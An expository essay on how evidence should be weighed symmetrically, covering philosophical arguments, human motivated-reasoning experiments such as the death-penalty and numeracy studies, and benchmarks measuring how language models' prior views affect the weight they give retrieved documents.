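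A different reply is to challenge evidentialism, the theory of justification behind Kelly's conclusion. Evidentialism holds that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence the person has at the time. *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* argues that the theory therefore counts beliefs as justified even when people protect them by gathering evidence in a biased way. Most people would judge those beliefs unjustified, which is some reason to think the theory is incomplete.

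In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) goes further than Kelly in defending the habit. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters. A person who finds a word that fits knows the puzzle has a solution, while a person who finds none cannot tell whether they have missed one, and should stay about 50% confident that there is a solution. Each attempt should make their beliefs more accurate on average. But over many puzzles their average confidence that solutions exist will predictably rise, because success raises it a lot and failure lowers it only a little. Searching for flaws can work the same way, since finding a flaw is clearer evidence than failing to find one. Dorst concludes that every step can be reasonable even though the series drifts in a direction the person could have predicted.

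Standard Bayesian models rule out this kind of drift because they require a person's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities that person expects to hold later. Anyone who expects to become more confident should therefore be more confident already. Dorst rejects that requirement for ambiguous evidence. Even if he is right about individuals, a designer who can foresee the drift can prevent much of it by making the agent run the same checks on both sides.

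Another of Kelly's examples shows why his defence helps an AI system less than it helps a person. He imagines relying on one informant for news of a man, Leopold. The informant passes on everything bad about Leopold and withholds everything good. A listener who does not know this is reasonable to think badly of Leopold. An agent answering a user is in the same position as the informant. The user may be reasonable to believe the answer, but that does not excuse the agent's selection of evidence.

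### When one mistake costs more than the other

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought people should be more confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

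Suppose missing a dangerous side effect is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A regulator should then issue a warning whenever the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the regulator starts at even odds, it should warn immediately. To drop the warning, it would need three independent studies that find no harm, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together, they would reduce the odds of harm to 1 to 27, a 3.6% chance.

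The regulator gives every study the same weight but sets a much higher threshold for acting on evidence of safety than on evidence of danger. If it also cut the weight of each "no harm" study from 3 to 1.5 out of caution, it would need eight of them instead of three. That would count the consequences of a mistake twice, much as the reader in the first example counted the prior twice.

A false alarm about a side effect may lead patients to stop taking a drug they need. If that would be worse than the side effect, caution calls for stronger evidence before giving a warning.

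The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. An AI system can often do the same, for example by estimating a product's risk and explaining why a cautious person might still avoid it.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of error still matter within the science itself, because researchers make uncertain choices long before they calculate a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin showed tumours. If a researcher counts every borderline slide as a tumour, the study will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms.

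A retrieval-augmented system makes similar choices when it decides whether an ambiguous abstract "found harm". Douglas's argument gives it a reason to lean towards caution in such cases, but not to describe clear results unequally. Users need to know that the system leans this way, because otherwise they may read a cautious classification as neutral and add their own caution to it.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

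False balance means presenting two sides as if they had similar support when they do not. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of a chemical, nine of which find no link with cancer. If they are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its finding, the odds against a link rise by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561. Real studies share data and methods, but even if the nine overlapped so much that they were worth only three independent ones, a reader who started at even odds should end at 9 to 1 against a link, a 90% probability that there is none. An answer that describes one study from each side would leave that reader at 50%.

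An answer can avoid false balance without making an exception to symmetric scepticism, because giving the ten studies equal weight already leads to an unequal conclusion. The answer should make that conclusion clear, but it can still describe the dissenting study fully. The user needs to know how much evidence each side has, and the number of paragraphs given to each side doesn't reliably show this.

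A system can also apply an uneven standard while trying to avoid false balance. It may leave out a position because it found only one paper in favor, after searching carefully for opposing evidence and barely looking for support. Or it may count nine news articles about a single study as nine sources. How much evidence a system finds for each side depends partly on how hard it looks, so it should search equally hard on both sides before giving one of them less space.

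False balance is harder to define for disputes about values, because the number of studies on each side cannot settle whether, for example, personal freedom matters more than public health. A system can give less space to a factual claim that the evidence contradicts and still present the moral arguments of the people who make it.

### Whether the user's opinion should count

None of these arguments justifies a system judging a study differently because of what the user hopes is true. The user's hope does not change how reliable a source is, how surprising a report is, or how many studies there are on each side.

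The user's circumstances can matter, though. A mistake about a drug may do more harm during pregnancy, so a pregnant user may need a more cautious recommendation. But the estimate of the risk should not depend on which answer the user hopes for. A user may also ask for the flaws in a study. The system should then look for them, but make clear that it has not examined the opposing studies in the same way.

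The best argument for user-dependent asymmetry is that a user's belief is testimony. *Persistent disagreement* describes the view of Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen that disagreement from an equally capable person undermines one's grounds for a belief. If someone with the same evidence, training and ability reaches the opposite conclusion, that is evidence of a mistake.

Suppose users with a certain background are right 70% of the time on a type of question, whichever answer is true. Such a user's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The system can include it as one more factor:

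posterior odds = prior odds × weight of the documents × weight of the user's opinion

Like the toxicologist's opinion on aspartame, this can change the answer but not the weight given to any document. The user's opinion should also count no more than the same opinion from an equally qualified third person, which is the comparison Atwell and colleagues made.

Often the user's opinion deserves almost no weight as evidence. A user who asks "That's fine, isn't it?" may be expressing a hope, and people hope their favorite drink is safe whether or not it is. If a user's belief comes from an article the system has already retrieved, counting both the belief and the article counts the article twice.

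The system can also discount an opinion when a known error explains why people hold it. *Belief in the Face of Controversy* gives the example of the many people who think Portland is the capital of Maine. They assume that a state's capital is its largest city, so their agreement is no reason to doubt that the capital is Augusta.

Kelly's *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010) criticizes the view that people who disagree should split the difference. That rule can make an irrational belief reasonable just because someone holds it. It also ignores who assessed the evidence correctly. Kelly argues that the original evidence must still count alongside the opinions. For an AI system, this means a user's confident claim should not displace the studies it contradicts.

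If a system with many users treats one user's belief about aspartame as testimony, it should treat every other user's belief about aspartame the same way, including opposing ones. Combining them all would produce the same estimate for everyone. The current user's opinion deserves special weight only if that user knows something the others do not.

Feeding a user's opinion back to them is also dangerous. Suppose a user is 90% sure that diet cola is safe, and the documents are evenly balanced. The system starts at even odds, counts the user's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and answers that diet cola is 70% likely to be safe. If the user treats this as an independent finding, they multiply their odds by 7/3 and become 95% sure. They should have stayed at 90%, because only their own opinion moved the answer away from even odds. To prevent this, the system can first report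 what the documents alone support.

Users sometimes have evidence that no document contains. A patient may report that a rash appeared each time they took a drug and cleared up each time they stopped. The system should take that seriously and ask about dates, doses and other medicines. It should do the same if a patient reports taking the drug repeatedly without a rash.

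## Motivated reasoning in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people judge evidence by its conclusion. In most of these experiments, researchers show people evidence of similar quality with opposite conclusions and compare their reactions. People usually rate the welcome evidence as better and work harder to find fault with the unwelcome evidence. It is less clear whether they do this because they want a conclusion to be true or because they already believe it, and whether it makes their views more extreme.

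### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One compared neighboring states, and the other tracked murder rates over time. The researchers swapped which method went with which finding, so that students would not seem to favor a conclusion just because they preferred the method behind it.

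In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got almost the same pattern. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Study rated | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
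| Finds no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

The opponents in 1979 had a low opinion of the study that supported their view, and a much lower opinion of the other one.

The students first read a card stating only each study's result, and even an unwelcome result moved them slightly towards its conclusion. They then read about the method, some published criticisms and the researchers' replies. After that, supporters of the death penalty said that the study finding no deterrence had made them more favorable to it, and opponents said that the study finding deterrence had made them less so. The students seem to have accepted unwelcome evidence until they had something to say against it. But in the replication, unwelcome results barely moved people even before they read the details.

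The objections were reasonable, such as a small sample or a failure to control for another cause of murder. But the experimenters had supplied a list of criticisms, so the experiment could not show whether people would think of them unaided.

### Scientists judging research

Training in research methods does not remove the bias. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another, so any single review would have been weak evidence of bias.

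Jonathan Koehler (1993) varied the quality of the research as well as its result. The blogger ersby (2013) describes the part on extrasensory perception in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 (38%) and 39 (30%) replied. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment in which a "sender" tries to transmit something to a "receiver" in another place. The report was either good or bad, depending on details such as how the experimenters randomized the trials and kept the two people apart, and its result was either positive or negative.

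Both groups rated experiments higher when the results supported their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10) and there were few sceptics, so it is weak evidence that the groups differed.

Koehler also asked for written comments, which did not match the marks very well. Most comments were negative regardless of the report, and the good reports did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. ersby suggests that some sceptics gave a low mark and then could not justify it in detail. In both this study and Koehler's other one, of 297 graduate students in the sciences, the bias was larger in overall verdicts than in answers to specific questions about the research.

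Later studies also found that prior beliefs affect how people judge research. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's findings before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's method more highly. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, compared psychologists with undergraduates. Only graduate students and faculty could spot weak experimental results, but beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the psychologists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'. So people can be better than others at telling good research from bad and also be more biased.

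### Checking for longer

Ratings record only people's final judgments, but Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) measured how long people took to accept a conclusion. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color.

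Everyone therefore watched a strip that did not change. Those for whom this was bad news watched longer before accepting the result. In effect, they used a different rule for when to stop collecting evidence.

In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on written arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

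The most thorough work of this kind is Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, using real arguments about gun control and affirmative action from campaign groups and political parties. The students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, all edited to similar length and complexity. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside, rate the arguments fairly and expect to explain the controversy to other students.

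This did not prevent the bias. Students with strong views and students who knew a lot about politics rated arguments on their own side as stronger. Those who knew least or cared least showed little or no bias in most of the comparisons. Taber and Lodge think this is because they lacked the means and the motive to defend an opinion.

A computer secretly recorded the reading times. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on opposing arguments, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent four to seven seconds longer on them, or 25% to 50% more time. Students with little knowledge and weak views spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

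Taber and Lodge tested whether extra reading time meant that people were giving an argument a fair hearing. They asked the students in the second experiment to list their thoughts about four of the arguments. Opposing arguments prompted far more thoughts, and nearly all of those thoughts were attacks.

The students also chose what to read on the other issue. Each student could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, which were labelled by source. Knowledgeable students chose 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. For example, knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

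This last result may not apply to every topic. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) report three studies in which shoppers choosing between products showed no tendency to look for information that favored the one they were leaning towards. Taber and Lodge call the earlier evidence on selective reading mixed, which they attribute to dull test materials. People may search more evenly when they are spending money and have no position to defend.

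### Whether people become more extreme

If people accept evidence that supports their view and look for flaws in the rest, a balanced set of evidence should leave the two sides further apart. Lord and colleagues reported this result, which became the most famous part of their study. Supporters of the death penalty said the two studies they read had together moved them 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

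These figures are the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. A more direct method is to ask people their opinions before and after they see the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found strong bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, and polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But Guess and Coppock say that no replication of the 1979 study using the direct method has found polarization. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are people with no opinion forming one rather than moderates becoming extreme.

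Guess and Coppock think the deeper problem is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. Everyone read one study from each side, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of either study alone. In their version, they randomly assigned people to read two studies finding deterrence, two finding none, one of each, or two with null results.

People's beliefs moved towards the evidence. Among those with moderate starting opinions, each study finding deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study finding the opposite lowered it by about 0.24. Among conservatives, each study finding the opposite lowered it by 0.50. The estimates for people with extreme opinions were less precise but in the same direction. Opinions about the death penalty itself moved less, as one might expect, since a person can favor it for reasons other than deterrence.

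The 118 people who read one study from each side are the same people who gave such biased ratings, so a person can call a study poor and still learn something from it. A low rating does not mean that the weight *w* is 1 or less, which is a reason not to use quality ratings to measure how much a document counted.

Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they compared opinions before and after, using six questions instead of one. Among the students who rated the affirmative action arguments, the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme. Polarization occurred among the students whose ratings were most skewed but not among the most even-handed. This is better evidence than self-reports, but Taber and Lodge had no control group either, and in the task where students chose their own reading, those who polarized had often read mostly one side.

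The finding that people rate evidence in a biased way has held up well in the exact replication and in many other designs, but the claim that mixed evidence generally polarizes people has not.

### Skin cream and gun bans

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found a way to keep the evidence identical down to the last digit. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version the table described a test of a new cream for skin rashes:

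| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream made people more likely to get worse: about 25% of those who used it did (75 of 298), compared with 16% of those who did not use it (21 of 128). Most people conclude that the cream works, because they see that the number of users who got better (223) is larger than the number of users who got worse (75), or larger than the number who got better without it (107). The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

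Other people got the same numbers with the column headings switched, so the right answer was that the cream helped. Two further versions kept the same arithmetic but replaced patients with cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime fell or rose.

Overall, 59% of people got it wrong. Kahan and colleagues had also tested everyone's numeracy, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with numbers. With the skin cream, people in the top tenth for numeracy were right 75% of the time, and politics made no real difference. With the gun ban, the top tenth were right only 57% of the time. Liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the correct answer was that crime went up.

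Numerate people were more partisan here than less numerate people. People with high numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favored their side than if it hurt their side. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

The likely explanation resembles what Dawson and colleagues found with their card puzzle. Numerate people glance at the table and get the easy, wrong answer, then look again and do the division only if that answer doesn't suit them. Less numerate people may want to reject the easy answer just as much, but cannot see how.

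Kahan and colleagues argue that motivated reasoning can be sensible for the individual. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that person may lose friends for holding the wrong opinion.

The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so even taken at face value the effect of numeracy could be quite small. Ballarini and Sloman tried to repeat the experiment in 2017 and found motivated reasoning, but did not find that it grew with numeracy. Kahan and Peters disputed that this was a real failure to replicate. The partisan gap is better supported than the effect of numeracy, and this one experiment is not enough to conclude that more able reasoners are always more biased.

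### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the account that most of this research now uses. People reason with accuracy goals, which are wishes to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular answer. Both work by influencing which memories, rules and methods a person uses on a problem.

Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to justify the conclusion they want with a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university remembers past successes more readily than past failures, and then feels that the evidence supports the hope. They don't notice that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity"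 for this.

A study by Sherman and Kunda shows both the bias and its limits. People read a detailed report saying that caffeine either worsens a serious disease or slows it. Heavy caffeine users were less persuaded by the first version, and light users by the second. The less persuaded readers also listed fewer strengths in the method and rated its parts as less sound. But everyone could tell the method's strong parts from its weak ones. Those who disliked the conclusion admitted that the strong parts were strong, though they rated them lower than other readers did.

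Accuracy goals can reduce some errors. When Philip Tetlock told participants in a mock murder trial that they would have to justify their verdict, they relied less on the evidence they had heard first. The warning worked only if it came before the evidence. But expecting to justify a prediction can also lead people to give weight to irrelevant details. General advice to be accurate often does nothing, as Taber and Lodge found with their student participants, so other researchers have tried specific instructions such as "consider the opposite".

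### Wanting a conclusion or already believing it

Nearly all these experiments compare people who differ in their prior beliefs as well as their wishes. A supporter of the death penalty hopes that it deters murder and also believes that it does. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that common designs for studying political reasoning confound the two. Randomly assigning the evidence does not solve this problem, because the participants' politics are not randomly assigned. As the last section showed, even a reader with no preferred conclusion can have good reason to doubt the source of a surprising report.

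Kunda describes critics in the 1970s who reinterpreted every supposed case of motivated reasoning as reasonable inference from prior beliefs. In one experiment, people who had failed a test of social sensitivity thought less of research supporting the test than people who had passed. Those who failed may have been protecting their pride, but anyone with good reason to think they are socially sensitive should doubt a test they fail.

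The same reply applies to the saliva test. Most people have no dangerous deficiency and know it, so someone told that green means healthy should expect green and give the strip more time. One result from the gun ban experiment also hints that expectations matter without politics. Someone of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed crime rising. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail.

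Some experiments better separate wishes from beliefs. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The women's doubts also disappeared when the health risk was minor. Prior beliefs don't easily explain this pattern, unless women who drink a lot of coffee had already looked into the matter more than men had.

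The best solution is to assign the goal at random. Ginossar and Trope gave people a well-known puzzle in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. The right answer depends partly on how common green cars are, which people usually ignore. People asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer used this information, even though they had no new reason to think the car was another color. Kunda notes that playing a lawyer might make people think harder in general. Ruling this out would require people with opposite goals, such as a second group acting for the other side.

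In several political experiments, researchers also assign the goal. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four of them. In one, by Bolsen and colleagues, people judged an energy law after learning where the parties stood on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position than a control group did. In another, by Druckman and colleagues, people rated arguments about oil drilling and immigration. They favored their own party's arguments only if the researchers had described the parties as polarized on the issue. Learning that the parties are polarized might give people information about the policy, but being told to justify their party affiliation hardly does.

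Wishes can affect reasoning, and Kunda is probably right that prior beliefs can't explain everything. But prior beliefs could explain the results of the most famous experiments. The ratings in the death penalty study show that people treated evidence differently depending on its conclusion, though not how much of this was due to motive and how much was reasonable.

### Liberals and conservatives

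Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Participants judged information that was identical except for which side it favored. The average bias was almost the same in both groups, with a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* likewise found the two groups similarly motivated to deny science that conflicted with their attitudes.

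Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this was a false equivalence. Most of the experimenters had not set out to compare the two sides, and they tended to choose topics and materials that would provoke both. An average over such topics may come out equal because of that choice. Baron and Jost also objected to the word "bias", because trusting information more when it fits what one already believes is not irrational in itself, and the experiments did not measure which group's beliefs were more accurate.

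Both points seem right, but they show only that the pooled experiments can't settle whether conservatives are more biased. The meta-analysis does establish the narrower point that when researchers reverse the political meaning of a piece of information, people on both sides change their opinion of it by similar amounts.

### Designing a fair comparison

The basic method is to reverse the conclusion and keep everything else the same. Kahan and colleagues did this most cleanly, because they only had to switch two column headings. This is harder with a full study, because the method and the finding are often linked. Lord and colleagues dealt with this by using two methods and pairing each one with both conclusions.

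Koehler's bad reports help show whether the judges were reading closely. If a judge rates a sloppy experiment and a careful one the same, equal treatment of the two conclusions may only reflect inattention. Mahoney and Koehler both used a version with no result as a baseline. Without one, a gap between two ratings could come from harshness towards one side, generosity to the other, or both.

Guess and Coppock's participants rated unwelcome studies poorly but still learned from them, so a test should measure changes in belief as well as opinions of the study. It should also measure effort separately, by recording how long people read, how many objections they raise, whose arguments they open and when they stop. These measures can reveal a bias that isn't visible in the verdict, since two people may both call a study sound when only one of them spent an hour trying to prove otherwise.

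These results may not apply to language models. Pate and colleagues ran the four political experiments on ten models, and the models' answers did not follow the human pattern. The experimental designs are easier to reuse, because a researcher can give the same model opposite goals in separate conversations without earlier opinions or party loyalty also varying.

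## How a model's own prior view affects the weight it gives evidence

A language model often leans towards one answer to a contested question before it reads any documents. It may then give less weight to documents that contradict this answer than to equally good documents that support it. To test for this, researchers put the documents directly into the model's input and keep the user's message neutral, so that neither the search nor the user's opinion can affect the result.

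A model can keep its answer and still have weighed the documents fairly. If it starts with 95% confidence in that answer and gives an opposing study a likelihood ratio of 3, its confidence should fall only to 86%. Its standard is asymmetric only if it would have given more weight to an equally good study supporting its answer.

### What makes a web page convincing

An influential early experiment by Wan and colleagues used ConflictingQA, the collection that contains the aspartame question. They gave a model a question and two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing paragraphs and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win-rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

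Paragraphs that closely matched the wording of the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs to check whether relevance was the cause. Adding a single line at the top saying the text was about the question raised the win-rate substantially, while adding scientific references made no difference or lowered it.

The experiment provides little evidence about priors, because its design mostly excluded them. The instructions told the models to use only the supplied text. Wan and colleagues also dropped any paragraph that failed to persuade the model when paired with an empty page. They did this to catch mislabelled paragraphs, but they may also have removed cases in which the model's prior was strong enough to outweigh a paragraph without any opposing text.

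Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, object that many of the questions are not neutral. Their examples include "Is Affirmative Action a form of reverse discrimination?" and "Is Evolution a proven theory?" A model that tends to agree with what a question suggests would lean towards "yes" regardless of the evidence. This is a good reason not to use the collection to measure how easily evidence changes a model's answer. The objection weakens the finding about relevance less, because Wan and colleagues kept the question the same when they edited a paragraph.

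The finding about scientific references may also be out of date. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared original machine learning studies with versions that had altered methods. Their explanations usually identified the flawed method, in over 86% of cases for the more capable models and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the models often picked the original study when the two versions appeared in one order but not in the other. They can evidently recognize a poor method when the task is to compare methods, but this does not show that they check studies they agree with as closely as studies they disagree with.

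### How far arguments move a model

Triedman and Shmatikov built a benchmark, MillStone, to measure how far arguments change a model's stance. It covers 107 issues from ProCon, with 517 arguments in favor and 498 against. They reworded each question as a neutral choice between two positions and required the model to pick one. They used six templates that varied which position came first.

Each model first answered without any arguments, which gave its baseline, and then with three other mixes of arguments:

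| Mix | Arguments supplied | Weight in the openness score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Not applicable |
| One-sided | All for the same side | 1 |
| Clear and convincing | Three for one side, one for the other | 2 |
| Balanced | Equal numbers for each side | 3 |

The study tested nine models, all older than today's leading models. Five answered questions on all 107 issues. To save money, the study tested the other four (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini) on only ten issues on which the first five strongly disagreed.

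In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. On 21 issues, all five of the fully tested models favored the same side this strongly. For example, all five always answered that AI is good for society. On other issues, the models had opposite priors. Llama 3.1 8B always answered that the US should keep the penny, while Claude Opus 4 gave that answer only 1.1% of the time.

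The openness score for an issue is

openness = (100/9) × Σ *w* × |*p* − *p*₀| × *f*

where *p*₀ is the share of "pro" answers at baseline, *p* is the share with a given mix of arguments, and *w* is here the weight in the table, not the evidence weight used earlier. The factor *f* is 1 if the model's most common answer flips and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model is 67% "pro" at baseline, and three arguments against and one in favor reduce this to 14%. The answer has flipped, so this mix adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum.

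Claude Opus 4 scored highest on the full set, at 7.14, and Llama 3.1 405B scored lowest, at 5.19. On the ten disputed issues, Grok 3 scored 10.58, 39.2% above the median.

These scores understate how readily the models changed their answers when the evidence opposed them. To score 100, a model would have to abandon its baseline under every mix of arguments, including mixes that support it. A model that started at 100% "pro" and switched completely only when most of the arguments were against would score just 33. Balanced mixes also count most toward the score, although a reader who weighs both sides equally usually has no reason to switch after reading equally good arguments for each. The score therefore measures how easily arguments change an answer, not whether a model applies the same standard to both sides. Triedman and Shmatikov do not claim that a higher score is better.

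When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When the arguments included one in favor, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted answers by more than 50% on at least one issue.

Arguments sometimes moved a model away from the side they supported. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12.2% more favorable to a TikTok ban when given one-sided arguments against the ban.

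| Model | Number of backfires | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13 | 1.1% |

Most of these cases are weak evidence that models react against arguments that conflict with their prior views. Each baseline has 90 answers, so a 1.1% shift is about one answer and could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4 has so many backfires because it often refused to take a side at baseline, as in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. Supplying any arguments, even balanced ones, ended the refusals, so its answers before and after are not really comparable.

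### Why a bigger shift may not mean a bigger weight

In the MillStone tests, arguments against a position often moved models further than arguments for it. Triedman and Shmatikov suggest this happened because most models leaned "pro" at baseline and so had more room to move down than up (a ceiling effect). The results also look like a lower standard of evidence for negative conclusions, but the ceiling effect is a simpler explanation.

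Suppose a model reads three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, so that together they multiply or divide its odds by 27:

| Starting probability | After three arguments in favor | After three arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% (up 46 points) | 4% (down 46 points) |
| 95% | 99.8% (up 5 points) | 41% (down 54 points) |

The weights are equal in both rows, but the arguments against seem to have about eleven times the effect in the second row. Comparing changes in odds would remove this illusion, but that is difficult with MillStone because a model that gives the same answer 90 times out of 90 could have any odds from high to almost infinite. The share of "pro" answers also differs from confidence. A model that is 60% sure might pick the same side every time, and a small loss of confidence could then reverse nearly all of its answers. This may partly explain why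 single arguments sometimes had such large effects.

Issues with an even baseline are more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku split 50–50 on whether to take down historic statues. With three arguments in favor and one against, it favored removal in 93.3% of its answers. With the proportions reversed, it opposed removal in only 59.4%. A ceiling effect cannot explain why the first shift was 43 points and the second 9. But people wrote these arguments for real debates, so the ones for removal may have been better.

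Two other studies suggest that ceilings do not fully explain such asymmetries, though neither uses documents about contested questions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that irrelevant negative cues lowered the marks GPT-4.1 gave to answers, while positive cues did not raise them. The positive cues still had no effect when stricter marking instructions cut its average mark from about 8.5 to 5.5, leaving plenty of room for increases. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compares how matched pressures in opposite directions affect moral choices. In about 40% of cases where models were neutral at baseline, the effects of the two directions differed significantly.

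Matching two models' baselines does not ensure that they respond equally to new evidence, because they can give the same answer with different firmness. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. For an observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50%. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

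Li and colleagues measured how much weight models gave their existing estimate, expressed as a number of new tosses. An estimate based on 64 tosses should count as much as 64 new ones, whether the model sees each result or only the totals. Across nine models, it counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when they saw each result and 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 in both formats.

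A firmly held estimate moves less in response to evidence in either direction, so firmness does not by itself create an asymmetry. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that one model is more biased than another just because its estimate moves less from the same starting point.

### When every document disagrees with the model

Real searches return groups of documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how models combine them. The study's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. In one experiment on 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed its prior answer.

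The models switched sides in 63% to 68% of cases, usually after one or two documents. In the rest, they kept their original answer even after seeing all the documents Naphade supplied.

The experiment can't show that the models were closed-minded about a third of the evidence, because it didn't test how much the same models would have shifted after reading documents that agreed with them. An automated rater also marked about three quarters of all the documents in the collection as weak, so some of the models may have been right not to switch.

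The models treated repetition as evidence, although ten versions of the same article should count about as much as one. When Naphade replaced the different documents with rewordings of a single one, the rate of switching rose to between 70% and 77%. In the detailed results for Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive at first, but the rewordings overtook them as the number of documents grew. A model that counts copies as independent sources can favor whichever side has more copies online, even if it has no prior view on the question.

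The order of documents also mattered. With one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its prior answer if the document supporting that answer came first. The ranking of search results could therefore reinforce a model's prior view.

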